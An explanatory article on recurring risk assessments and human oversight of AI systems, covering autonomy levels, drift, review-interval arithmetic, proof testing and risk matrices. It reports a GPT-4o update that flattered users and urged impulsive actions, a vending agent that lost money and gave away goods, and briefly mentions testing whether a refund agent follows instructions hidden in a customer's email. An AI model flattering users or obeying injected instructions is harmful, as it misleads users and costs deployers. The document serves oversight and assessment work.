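# Recurring risk assessments of AI systems and the limits of human oversight

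## What recurring risk assessment and human oversight are

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) commonly rely on two practices to keep it from doing harm. A recurring risk assessment is a documented review of what an AI system could do wrong in its present use, which the organisation repeats at set intervals and after significant changes. In human oversight, people monitor the system while it is in use and have the knowledge, authority and means to correct, override or stop it. A hospital might apply both to a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist checks the tool's findings as they come in. Once a year, a small group reviews the recorded errors and any changes in the scanners, software and patients, then decides whether the hospital should keep using the tool in the same way.

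The worry that oversight weakens as systems become more complex and do more on their own is older than modern AI. Researchers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have studied similar problems for decades, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

### What makes an assessment recurring

A check before deployment covers a system at one time and in one place, so even an accurate check may be of little use elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. Claude was working as an AI agent, a system that uses tools to plan and take several steps towards a goal without a human instruction for each step. The machine lost money. A second attempt, with improved models and better oversight tools, went substantially better in Anthropic's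 offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

A recurring risk assessment repeats the earlier assessment for the system's current use. It is due on a regular schedule and after any significant change, meaning a change to the model, data, permissions or use that makes the last assessment misleading.

Continuous automatic monitoring is different from a recurring risk assessment. Software tracks errors or response times and raises an alarm when a number leaves its normal range. It measures only what somebody chose to measure, and it cannot determine whether that choice still makes sense. Its records can serve as evidence for an assessment but cannot replace one.

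An audit is an assessment against stated criteria by someone independent of the people who build or run the system. Managers and users can carry out a recurring assessment themselves. They know the work better than an outsider, but they have more reason to want a favorable result.

### Who sees what, and who can change it

| Role | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: makes the system | Its design and test results, plus the problems that customers report back | The model, its built-in limits, the screens and buttons that overseers get |
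| Deployer: uses the system in its own work, under its managers' direction | Records of use, complaints, staffing | Which tasks the system gets, its permissions, who oversees it, whether it runs at all |
| User: works with the system day to day | Single outputs and the case behind each | Whether to accept an output or report it |
| Overseer: watches the system or approves its actions | Approval requests, alarms, logs | The action at hand, by approving, correcting, overriding or stopping it |

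The EU's AI Act distinguishes developers from deployers in much the same way. The European Commission's *Article 3* page uses the term "provider" for the developer and defines the deployer as whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

The person who uses an AI system is often also the person who oversees it. Hospitals may separate these roles. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, emergency clinicians and radiologists use the tool, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance for drift. Someone who runs an AI agent at their desk usually has no colleagues to audit their decisions or monitor the agent. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that developers and deployers should share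 the work with them.

Naming a person also leaves the kind of oversight unclear. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, two practitioners writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complain that organisations promise a "human in the loop" without settling what this human must know. The person might understand the business or know where the tool fails, and might have the authority to overrule the tool or only be able to report a fault. The AI Act partly settles this for high-risk systems. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

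### In the loop, on the loop, and degrees of autonomy

A tool that handles refund requests for an online shop might have three settings. At the first, the tool only makes a recommendation, and a clerk reads the request and the recommendation and makes the payment herself. At the second, the tool prepares the payment and waits for her approval. The clerk is then in the loop, meaning that a person approves each action before it happens. At the third, the tool pays as requests arrive, while a supervisor is on the loop, meaning that she watches a running list and can halt the tool. If the person does nothing, the tool pays no refunds at the second setting but keeps paying them at the third.

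Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without human approval or instruction. It comes in degrees, and the refund tool has more of it at each setting even though the underlying model stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a research agent at five levels, keeping its model, tools and request the same. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Each level is named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The operator plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. The agent contacts the approver only when it needs a password or a signature on something consequential. The observer can read the activity log, but can control the agent only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

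On this account, autonomy is a design decision, separate from both ability and access. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces scales of this kind to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher levels.

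The level of oversight can vary between actions of the same tool. The shop could let the tool pay small refunds alone and hold large ones for the clerk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this sort of arrangement, in which humans make decisions at defined points that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Dinstein and Kim would likewise rely on periodic checks when a chatbot helps customers find a form, but would consider a person in the loop when it approves a reimbursement.

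### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. It uses "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. It uses "oversight" for management and governance or for review after the fact, which mostly serves to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid future ones. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering a control, so a supervisor who watches refunds go out has not prevented anything until they trigger one.

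In the shop, a software limit of €200 per refund is a control. The clerk's approval is also a control, provided she can actually refuse. The supervisor with the running list exercises oversight, and her halt button is the control that lets her act on what she sees. A manager who reviews last month's refunds exercises oversight too, and she may recover some of the money because payments can sometimes be reversed.

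The border depends on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector can be described as overseeing a separate machine, or as part of a single system with a person in its loop. They leave the choice to management but want it documented, along with the purpose of the inspection and how it achieves that purpose.

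"Human oversight" is normally used more loosely, to cover both watching a system and stopping it. The AI Act uses it this way. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and override it or bring it to a safe halt. The narrower distinction between watching and stopping is still useful for asking any organisation that offers human oversight as a safeguard exactly what the overseer can stop. Manheim and Homewood warn that some approval steps are a formality in which a person confirms what the computer has already settled. By their standard, saying that there is a human in the loop does not show that anyone meaningfully supervises the system. The organisation has to argue that its method of oversight is sufficient for the risk.

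### How the two practices fit together

Oversight of a system in use covers single actions over seconds to hours, while risk assessment covers the whole arrangement, including the oversight, over weeks to years. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which, for example, a designer watches results across many cases and eventually retrains the model. Systemic oversight can run over days or weeks and overlaps with assessment.

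Neither recurring risk assessment nor human oversight can replace the other. An annual review will not stop a bad refund on the day it is issued. An overseer who sees one case at a time may never notice that the tool refuses one group of customers more often than another, since each refusal can look reasonable on its own. A review of many decisions together can reveal that pattern.

Risk assessment and human oversight have to inform each other. The overseer's corrections, overrides and complaints are some of the best evidence for an assessment. Assessors use the results to decide which actions need approval, what the overseer sees, and how much work each overseer has. They should also check whether the assumptions behind the oversight still hold. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that someone on board can take over in heavy rain. When the operator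 starts using the car to carry children, no one on board can take over, so the oversight is lost even though the software hasn't changed.

Feng and colleagues propose formally linking recurring risk assessment and human oversight. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given set of tools and environment. A change to the tools or the environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply for renewal.

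### The argument that oversight weakens

The worry about human oversight can be set out as an argument in five steps.

1. To prevent harm by intervening, an overseer must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and act while the harm is still preventable.
2. The more complex a system is, the less well its overseer understands what it is doing.
3. The more autonomy a system has, the more actions it takes per overseer, and the less time the overseer has for each.
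4. AI systems are becoming more complex, and organisations are giving them more autonomy.
5. Therefore human oversight prevents a smaller share of harms as AI systems advance.

The first premise is close to a definition. It resembles four requirements that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts from earlier work: an effective overseer has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise the risk, is in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for instance), and wants to do the job properly. The premise adds time, which that paper does not list separately. But stopping a system takes less understanding than correcting it, so an overseer who may stop it on suspicion alone needs to know less than one who must first explain the fault.

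Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical, though the third is partly arithmetic. A clerk who approves 200 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 144 seconds for each, and at 2,000 refunds she has a little over 14. Experiments are needed to measure how much worse she checks at 14 seconds, and how much she is affected by approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up.

Premise 3 also conflates two kinds of time pressure. A clerk in the loop can take as long as she likes over any one refund, because it waits for her decision, but she has limited attention to divide among them all. When a supervisor is on the loop, payments go out without waiting, so the supervisor can intervene only between the first visible sign of trouble and the point when the money can no longer be recovered.

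Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion holds only if other things are equal. Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude measure of supervision, which multiplies the share of cases it covers by the share of failures it detects and the share of those it remedies. If each share is 90 per cent, supervision deals with about 73 per cent of failures. Volume can lower the first share, complexity the second and speed the third, but better tools could raise any of them again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It proposes a mixture of approval checkpoints, monitoring, review in batches and oversight with AI assistance, with looser approval rules for agents that have proved reliable. Premise 4 also depends on autonomy, and if Feng and colleagues are right that autonomy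 is a design decision, an organisation can decline to grant it, though this would mean some loss of speed.

Harm can fall even when oversight weakens. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors a year and its overseers catch 80 of them. Its successor makes ten a year and they catch four. The overseers now catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, but the number they miss has fallen from 20 to six. Real systems may not improve that fast, however, and the errors that remain may be the worse ones.

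Assessors are also human, so part of the argument applies to them. The premise about time mostly doesn't, because they can spend a week on one incident, replay the logs and call in a specialist. But the premise about complexity applies to them as much as to overseers. Manheim and Homewood distinguish two reasons why human reviewers miss mistakes: they are fallible, or they lack the understanding that a given type of failure requires. Further review helps with fallibility but not with a lack of understanding, because another assessor who understands the system no better will probably miss the same thing.

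## Why an assessment goes out of date, and how often to repeat it

After an assessment, the developer may update the model, the incoming data may shift, staff may find new uses, and the deployer may give the tool more permissions or connect it to other software. Overseers also tend to check a tool less closely once they trust it. Any of these can be a significant change, and most can happen without a decision by the deployer's managers.

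### Updates by the developer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. A deployer that had assessed ChatGPT in March could easily still have been relying on that assessment in late April.

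The product around a model can also change while the model stays the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse for some users in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning so that the tool would respond faster. It reversed this after 34 days.
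- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions. The tool carried on working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. Anthropic fixed this after 15 days.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write shorter answers. One of the tests that the company ran afterwards showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

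A deployer that stayed on Opus 4.6 and checked only whether the model's name had changed would have missed all three faults. Quarterly reviews would not have helped much either. A review on a random day in the quarter has about a 37% chance of falling within a 34-day fault and a 4% chance of falling within a four-day one. Even a review during a fault might have found nothing, since Anthropic's own staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

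Both accounts come from developers that noticed a problem and chose to publish it, so we can't tell from them how often updates do harm. They are better evidence that a developer's tests can miss a change that users notice within days.

### Changes in the data

A model can become less useful even when nobody changes it. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a score to estimate how likely each of more than five million patients is to enter hospital or die within 90 days. The VA trained the model on records from 2016 and put it into use in January 2019. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) calculated scores for each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened to the patients. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, 18.3% entered hospital or died after the 2016 scoring, but only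 14.3% did so after the 2020 scoring. The paper estimates that this decline added 18,288 false positives, or patients wrongly marked as high-risk.

Most of the fall happened because hospital stays and deaths became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, while the score still marked a tenth of patients as high-risk. In both years it picked out about 48% of the patients who entered hospital or died, so its ability to rank patients had barely changed. But more of the patients on the list that staff worked from now did not need the attention.

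Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and most of the shifts in the data came with the COVID-19 pandemic. If the VA had been choosing a review interval in 2018, the two stable years would have given it no reason to expect the later shifts.

More recent evidence also shows slow decline. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their intended use. One system predicted which hospital patients would need intensive care within 24 hours. Before deployment, it had an 82% chance of scoring a random patient who later needed intensive care above one who did not. That chance was 81% in the first six months of use and 78% after that.

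The risk estimates themselves became inaccurate sooner. Kopanitsa measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread about as widely as the real ones and falls below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. The slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and then to 0.71. If a ward acts whenever the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold, the wrong number of patients will cross it.

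The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results that had not yet arrived, than with changes in the patients. This association comes from four anonymous systems at one organisation, so it is weak evidence about causes. The systems also declined at different speeds. The ranking ability of a tool for supporting diagnoses fell only from 84% to 82% over the whole period. It would be hard to derive a standard expiry date from results like these.

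### New uses, permissions and connections

In October 2025, West Midlands Police sent a report about an upcoming football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv to the group that advises Birmingham on the safety of public events. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated. The force's chief constable told him, and later told a committee of MPs, that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. But according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), another interviewee said that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Some of the report's material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, which would normally have checked it.

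The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed, and he thought that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case. The advisory group had recommended excluding the away fans before it received this report. So AI was only a small part of what went wrong. It is more troubling for risk assessment that the head of the force denied a use of AI that had already happened, because managers cannot schedule a review of a use they don't know about. According to a Commons statement on the site Parallel Parliament (2026), the force was still considering AI at the time and had not authorised it.

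New uses can also make an old fault more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. An overly agreeable model is a nuisance when it helps with a spreadsheet, but it could seriously harm someone who asks whether to stop taking their medication.

Permissions and connections tend to grow in small steps. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example lets its refund tool read customers' emails to judge their complaints better. The last assessment considered wrong payments. Now the tool might also reveal personal data, or follow instructions a fraudster has written into an email. The deployer may not have asked for the new function. The US Government Accountability Office report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a federal agency that bought software for tracking building maintenance. The vendor offered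 a chatbot with it, although the agency had not required one.

### How often to review

The chance that a change slips in between two reviews can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose that significant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, and that reviews take place every T years. Divide the time between two reviews into n short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about rT/n, so the chance of no change in any slice is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT). The chance of at least one unreviewed change before the next review is therefore:

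1 − e^(−rT)

Four significant changes a year is a plausible rate for a tool built on a commercial chatbot. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, and that leaves out new uses, new permissions and shifts in the data. On the other hand, not every update matters to every deployer. At four changes a year, the model gives these results:

| Time between reviews | Chance of at least one unreviewed change before the next review | Average share of the time with an unreviewed change |
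|---|---|---|
| One year | 98% | 75% |
| Three months | 63% | 37% |
| One month | 28% | 15% |

To bring the chance of an unreviewed change down to 10%, the deployer would have to review the tool every nine or ten days.

Real changes are not quite random and often come in clusters, for instance when a new model leads staff to try new tasks. Because of this clustering, fewer intervals contain a change than the formula predicts, but those that do may contain several. If a developer releases updates on a fixed schedule, nearly every long interval will contain one, but the deployer can plan reviews to follow them.

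Few organisations could carry out a full review every ten days, so calendar reviews need event triggers as well. These are rules that start a review immediately after a given event, such as a new model version, a new permission, a new group of users or a sudden rise in complaints. If triggers catch three of every four significant changes, the changes they miss arrive at a rate of one a year, and the chance that at least one happens between quarterly reviews is 22%. That is better than the 28% for monthly reviews without triggers. The combined approach also takes less work, because the deployer would carry out four scheduled reviews and about three triggered ones a year instead of twelve, and a triggered review can often be limited to whatever has changed.

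Triggers can't replace scheduled reviews, because they work only when somebody notices the event. OpenAI did not announce its update, Anthropic did not know about its own bug, and the police chief did not acknowledge that his staff had used Copilot. When data shifts gradually, there is no single event to notice. Scheduled reviews are meant to catch the changes that triggers miss. Safety engineers already combine the two. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), for example, expects chemical plant operators to test their automatic safety equipment at regular intervals and to manage changes as they happen.

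### Safeguards that fail silently

Safeguards can also break between reviews. Suppose a software update disables the refund tool's €200 limit. Small refunds go out as before, so nobody notices the fault until the tool issues a very large one. Engineers look for hidden faults like this with a proof test, a deliberate check that a safety device still works.

Let a safeguard fail at a rate of f a year, and let somebody test it every T years. If failures are rare, the expected number between two tests is fT. A failure happens on average halfway between tests, so it goes unnoticed for about T/2. Over an interval of length T, the share of the time that the safeguard is out of order is therefore about:

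fT × (T/2) ÷ T = fT/2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the same formula, which it takes from the engineering standard BS EN 61508-6. If a safeguard fails once in five years on average, f is 0.2. With annual tests it is out of order about 10% of the time, and with quarterly tests about 2.5%.

The formula assumes that the test finds every dangerous fault and that repair is immediate or very quick compared with the time between tests. The first assumption is often false. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* notes that some components cannot be tested without destroying them, and that some test methods are too narrow to reveal every fault.

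HSE also limits the formula to devices that are needed no more than about once a year, because a test is meant to find the fault before the device is needed in an emergency. An AI safeguard may be needed every day. If the fault stays hidden, the safeguard is still out of order for the same share of the time, but the consequences are different. For example, a refund limit that is out of order 10% of the time lets through roughly a tenth of the excessive payments it should have stopped.

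### The cost of frequent reviews

Frequent reviews take up the time of people who are hard to find. GAO interviewed officials at five US agencies about buying AI, and officials at all five reported limited access to specialists such as data scientists and difficulty deciding how to test AI systems before and after purchase. Contracts can also limit testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to save time when it bought a planning tool, and then could not require the vendor to run more tests. Industrial firms have similar complaints about proof tests, which Process Engineering's *Optimising the proof test burden* describes as a significant part of maintenance and shutdown work.

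Extra tests also bring diminishing returns. In the example above, going from one test a year to four cuts the time out of order by 7.5 percentage points, while adding eight more, to reach twelve a year, cuts it by less than two further points.

The proof-test formula can be extended to find a sensible interval. Suppose that each test costs C, and that the harm would cost H a year if the safeguard were permanently out of order. The expected yearly cost of tests and harm together is C/T + HfT/2, which is lowest when:

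T = √(2C/(fH))

If a test costs €2,000, the harm would be €100,000 a year and f is 0.2, the best interval is about 0.45 years (5.4 months). Few deployers know f or H well enough to take the result literally, so the formula is more useful for comparing tools. Because of the square root, a tool that could do four times as much harm should be tested twice as often, if everything else is equal.

### Continuous monitoring instead of periodic reviews

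Software that monitors a system continuously can reveal possible problems sooner than checks that depend on outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, missing and late inputs were visible as soon as the system made a prediction, while the outcomes needed to check the prediction took between a day and eight weeks to arrive. A hospital that tracked missing inputs could have started investigating long before it had enough outcomes to prove that anything was wrong. Kolla and colleagues recommend automatic alerts alongside regular performance audits.

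Choosing what to monitor is harder. Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that indirect signals can miss changes that matter to patients, while direct monitoring requires outcome data that may not be available. Many health systems also lack the equipment and expertise to do either kind of monitoring routinely.

Even good data are of little use if they are used to calculate the wrong measure. If the VA had monitored only its score's overall accuracy, it would have seen no change, because the score classified 89.87% of patients correctly in both 2016 and 2020. Most patients neither enter hospital nor die within 90 days, and correct predictions about them make up most of the total, so the increase in false positives among high-risk patients did not show up in overall accuracy. OpenAI had a more basic problem with GPT-4o, since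 its pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy.

An example from HSE shows why more frequent measurement does not solve this. Engineers can test a valve fully only when the plant shuts down every four years. With illustrative failure rates, the valve is out of order 3.2% of the time on average. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect some of the faults, reduces this to 1.5%. But if engineers ran the partial test every hour, the figure would still be 1.4%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that the partial test can't detect. Continuous monitoring has the same limit, because it also detects only some of the faults.

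People who use a system sometimes notice faults that its metrics miss. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off, and Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to identify and fix the problems in Claude Code. Such reports are hard to interpret, and Anthropic at first struggled to tell them apart from the normal variation in complaints. A periodic review gives assessors time to read the reports together and decide whether the deployer should measure something new. OpenAI made such a change after its failed update, when it began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks.

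## How managers and users carry out an assessment

The best-known public guide to this work is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under each, it lists outcomes an organisation should reach, such as having a way to inventory its AI systems. The outcomes are neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the accompanying playbook of suggested actions afterwards.

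The nine steps below put the main outcomes in an order that suits a tool already in use.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| List the tools | Purchase records, software logs, answers from staff | An inventory with an owner for each tool |
| State the intended use | Contracts, policies, the managers' purpose | Permitted tasks, users, data and limits, in writing |
| Record what has changed | The last assessment, vendor notices, current settings | A dated list of differences |
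| Collect reports and incidents | Complaints, overrides, corrections, interviews | A log of failures and cases to investigate |
| Test a sample | Records of real outputs or actions, prepared test cases | Error rates and the cost of the errors |
| Rate the risks | The changes, reports and test results | A ranked list with reasons |
| Choose measures | The ranked list, the cost of each option | Changes to make, each with an owner and a deadline |
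| Accept what remains | The risks left after those changes | A named person's decision to continue, restrict or stop |
| Set the next date and triggers | The expected rate of change and the possible harm | A date, and events that start an earlier review |

Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent issues 10,000 refunds a month and gets 0.4% of them, or 40, wrong. At the last assessment, the agent could refund at most $200 at a time. Somebody has since raised the cap to $5,000.

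### The inventory, the intended use and the changes

Inventories are often incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 20 US federal agencies and found missing or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Some didn't show whether a tool was planned or already in use, and two listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations, including correcting the 15 inventories. By July 2025, agencies had implemented four of the 35, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

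Purchase records also omit free tools, as well as features that come with other software, such as the chatbot in a federal agency's maintenance system. Assessors therefore have to ask staff what they use.

A statement of intended use often fails because it is too vague. "Helps customers with refunds" would describe the agent under either cap, whereas "Refunds up to $200 for goods returned within 30 days, and passes every other request to a clerk" would make it obvious that the new cap departs from the intended use. For a tool already in use, NIST also advises the organisation to re-evaluate the business case, because the original reason for buying the tool may no longer apply.

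When recording changes, assessors can easily overlook those outside the model. For example, the vendor's list of model updates would not include a change to a refund cap, because the cap is a setting. Assessors should compare the current settings and permissions line by line with those in the last assessment.

### Users' reports and incidents

Staff often know about faults that nobody has recorded. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an AI model to find damaged buildings in aerial images. Its officials told the vendor that the model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. The Government Accountability Office found that they did not document this feedback. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, and colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract had no written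 warning.

Complaints give a one-sided sample of errors. A customer who gets too little money will probably complain, while one who gets $500 too much may not. If the retailer counted only complaints, it would underestimate overpayments, the errors that cost it the most.

An incident log can also be too narrow. Many organisations built their logs for security breaches, but a secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* points out. For example, a security team might never record a wrong refund because no intruder was involved. The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users for such incidents also still need to be clarified, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.) Until they are, each deployer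 needs to tell its staff where to send a report and who must answer it.

### Testing a sample of refunds

Small samples often miss rare errors. If each refund has a 0.4% chance of being wrong, the chance that a random sample of n refunds contains no error is 0.996ⁿ. For 100 refunds, this is 67%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, assessors need to sample about 750 refunds.

Even that sample may miss the expensive errors. Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 refunds are above $200 and four of those are wrong. A random sample of 750 would include seven or eight of the large refunds on average, and it would have a 73% chance of missing all four of those errors. It is better to check all 100 large refunds and a random sample of the rest. Assessors can then estimate the error rate separately for each group.

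### Testing a bought system

A deployer usually cannot inspect the model inside a tool that it has bought, but it can test what the tool does. For the refund agent, it could use a copy that cannot move real money and run several kinds of test:

- Give the agent past cases with known correct answers, and run the same cases again after each update.
- Repeat one case many times, since the agent may not always give the same answer.
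- Change a detail that should make no difference, such as the customer's name.
- Request a refund just above the cap, or hide an instruction to pay in a customer's email.
- Disconnect the order database and see whether the agent stops or guesses.

The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other US agencies, uses the first of these methods. It repeatedly runs leading models through the same performance tests, partly to decide whether new versions are worth their higher prices. Under the federal guidance that GAO describes, the test data should be as similar as possible to the data in real use, and the vendor should not have access to them. A vendor that knew the test cases could tune its tool to pass them.

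The vendor's own figures are a poor substitute for the deployer's assessment. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that a developer's measures of risk may not match the deployer's, and that the developer may not disclose how it arrived at them. The deployer can't simply buy a standard test either. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

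Tests from outside also cannot rule out rare faults. If 750 random test cases produce no error, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.4%. In the example, there could still be up to about 40 wrong refunds a month. The tests don't show why the agent makes a mistake either, so the deployer can't be sure that a fix for one case will work for similar ones.

Much of what a deployer can test depends on its contract. The US Department of Defense first funded Maven, a programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images, without well-defined requirements. Officials learned they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and are adding performance requirements to the follow-on contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. A retailer has less bargaining power, but it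 can ask for a test copy, complete logs and notice of updates before it signs.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The most the retailer can lose on the 40 monthly errors is $8,000 (40 × $200) with the $200 cap and $200,000 with the $5,000 cap. The agent is 99.6% accurate in both cases, so a review that measures only accuracy would show no change.

Both figures are upper limits, because most refunds are well below the cap. Suppose the average wrong refund used to be $60, for a loss of $2,400 a month. Now 36 of the errors still average $60, but the four large ones average $3,000. The monthly loss is now $14,160 ($2,160 + $12,000), nearly six times what it was.

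The error rate might also rise, since a higher cap gives fraudsters more reason to try. A serious fault would cost more too. If the agent paid every customer the maximum for one day, it would issue about 333 wrong refunds, costing about $67,000 under the old cap and $1.7 million under the new one.

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Accuracy measures only the probability. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, focuses more on the consequences. It suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, how much it is allowed to do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only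 helps with internal drafts.

### Rating the risks

Many organisations rate risks on a grid called a risk matrix. Assessors score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, multiply the two scores and deal with the highest results first. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, argues that these grids give very different risks the same rating, can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and so can misdirect money. It adds that the inputs are partly subjective, so two people can rate the same risk differently.

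The ranking error arises because the numbers from 1 to 5 are ranks, not amounts. Suppose each step in likelihood is a tenfold increase in frequency, from once in 100 years to 100 times a year, and each step in severity is a tenfold increase in loss, from $100 to $1 million. A $1 million loss once in 100 years costs $10,000 a year on average and scores 1 × 5 = 5. A $10,000 loss once in ten years costs $1,000 a year on average but scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the grid ranks the smaller risk higher.

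Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing if the more likely harms are milder. Suppose a two-by-two grid divides probability and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, at 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with probability 0.7 and severity 0.05 is high on one scale, so the grid rates it "medium", although its expected harm is only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. A risk with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both scales, so the grid rates it "low", but its expected harm is 0.14. Here every "low" risk has an expected harm above 0.125 and every "medium" risk has one below 0.125, so the grid always gives the higher rating to the risk with less expected harm. The refund agent's errors have a similar pattern, with many small mistakes and a few large ones.

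Cox advised caution with risk matrices rather than a ban, and said users should explain the judgements behind them. Levine, in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012), argued for logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the likelihood or the loss by a constant factor. On the tenfold scales above, assessors should add the ranks instead of multiplying them, which gives the two risks scores of 6 and 5 and puts them in the right order. Duijm, in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015), preferred continuous scales to separate cells, which hide the differences between risks in the same cell.

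These repairs fix the arithmetic but not the ratings that go into it. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), Ball and Watt found that assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that much of the disagreement remained after lengthy reflection. A grid is still useful for starting a discussion quickly and separating trivial risks from serious ones, but it is bad for deciding between two serious risks. It can also hide a change completely. If the retailer's grid lists "wrong refund" as likely but minor, no one has to revise that entry when the cap rises.

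Where records exist, assessors can instead state the risk in money, as $14,160 a month at present and at most $200,000 unless the error rate rises. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance in which organisations describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. For harms with no sensible price, assessors can write down who could be hurt, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the harm. The OCC framework has no mandatory scoring formula. OCC examiners may consider reversibility, permissions and the sensitivity of the data, among other factors, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

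### Choosing measures and accepting what remains

NIST lists four responses to a risk: reduce it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Restoring the old cap would cut the retailer's maximum loss from ordinary errors to $8,000 a month, whereas halving the agent's error rate would still leave a maximum of $100,000. Teams often choose a response that improves the number they already track, even if another would reduce the harm more.

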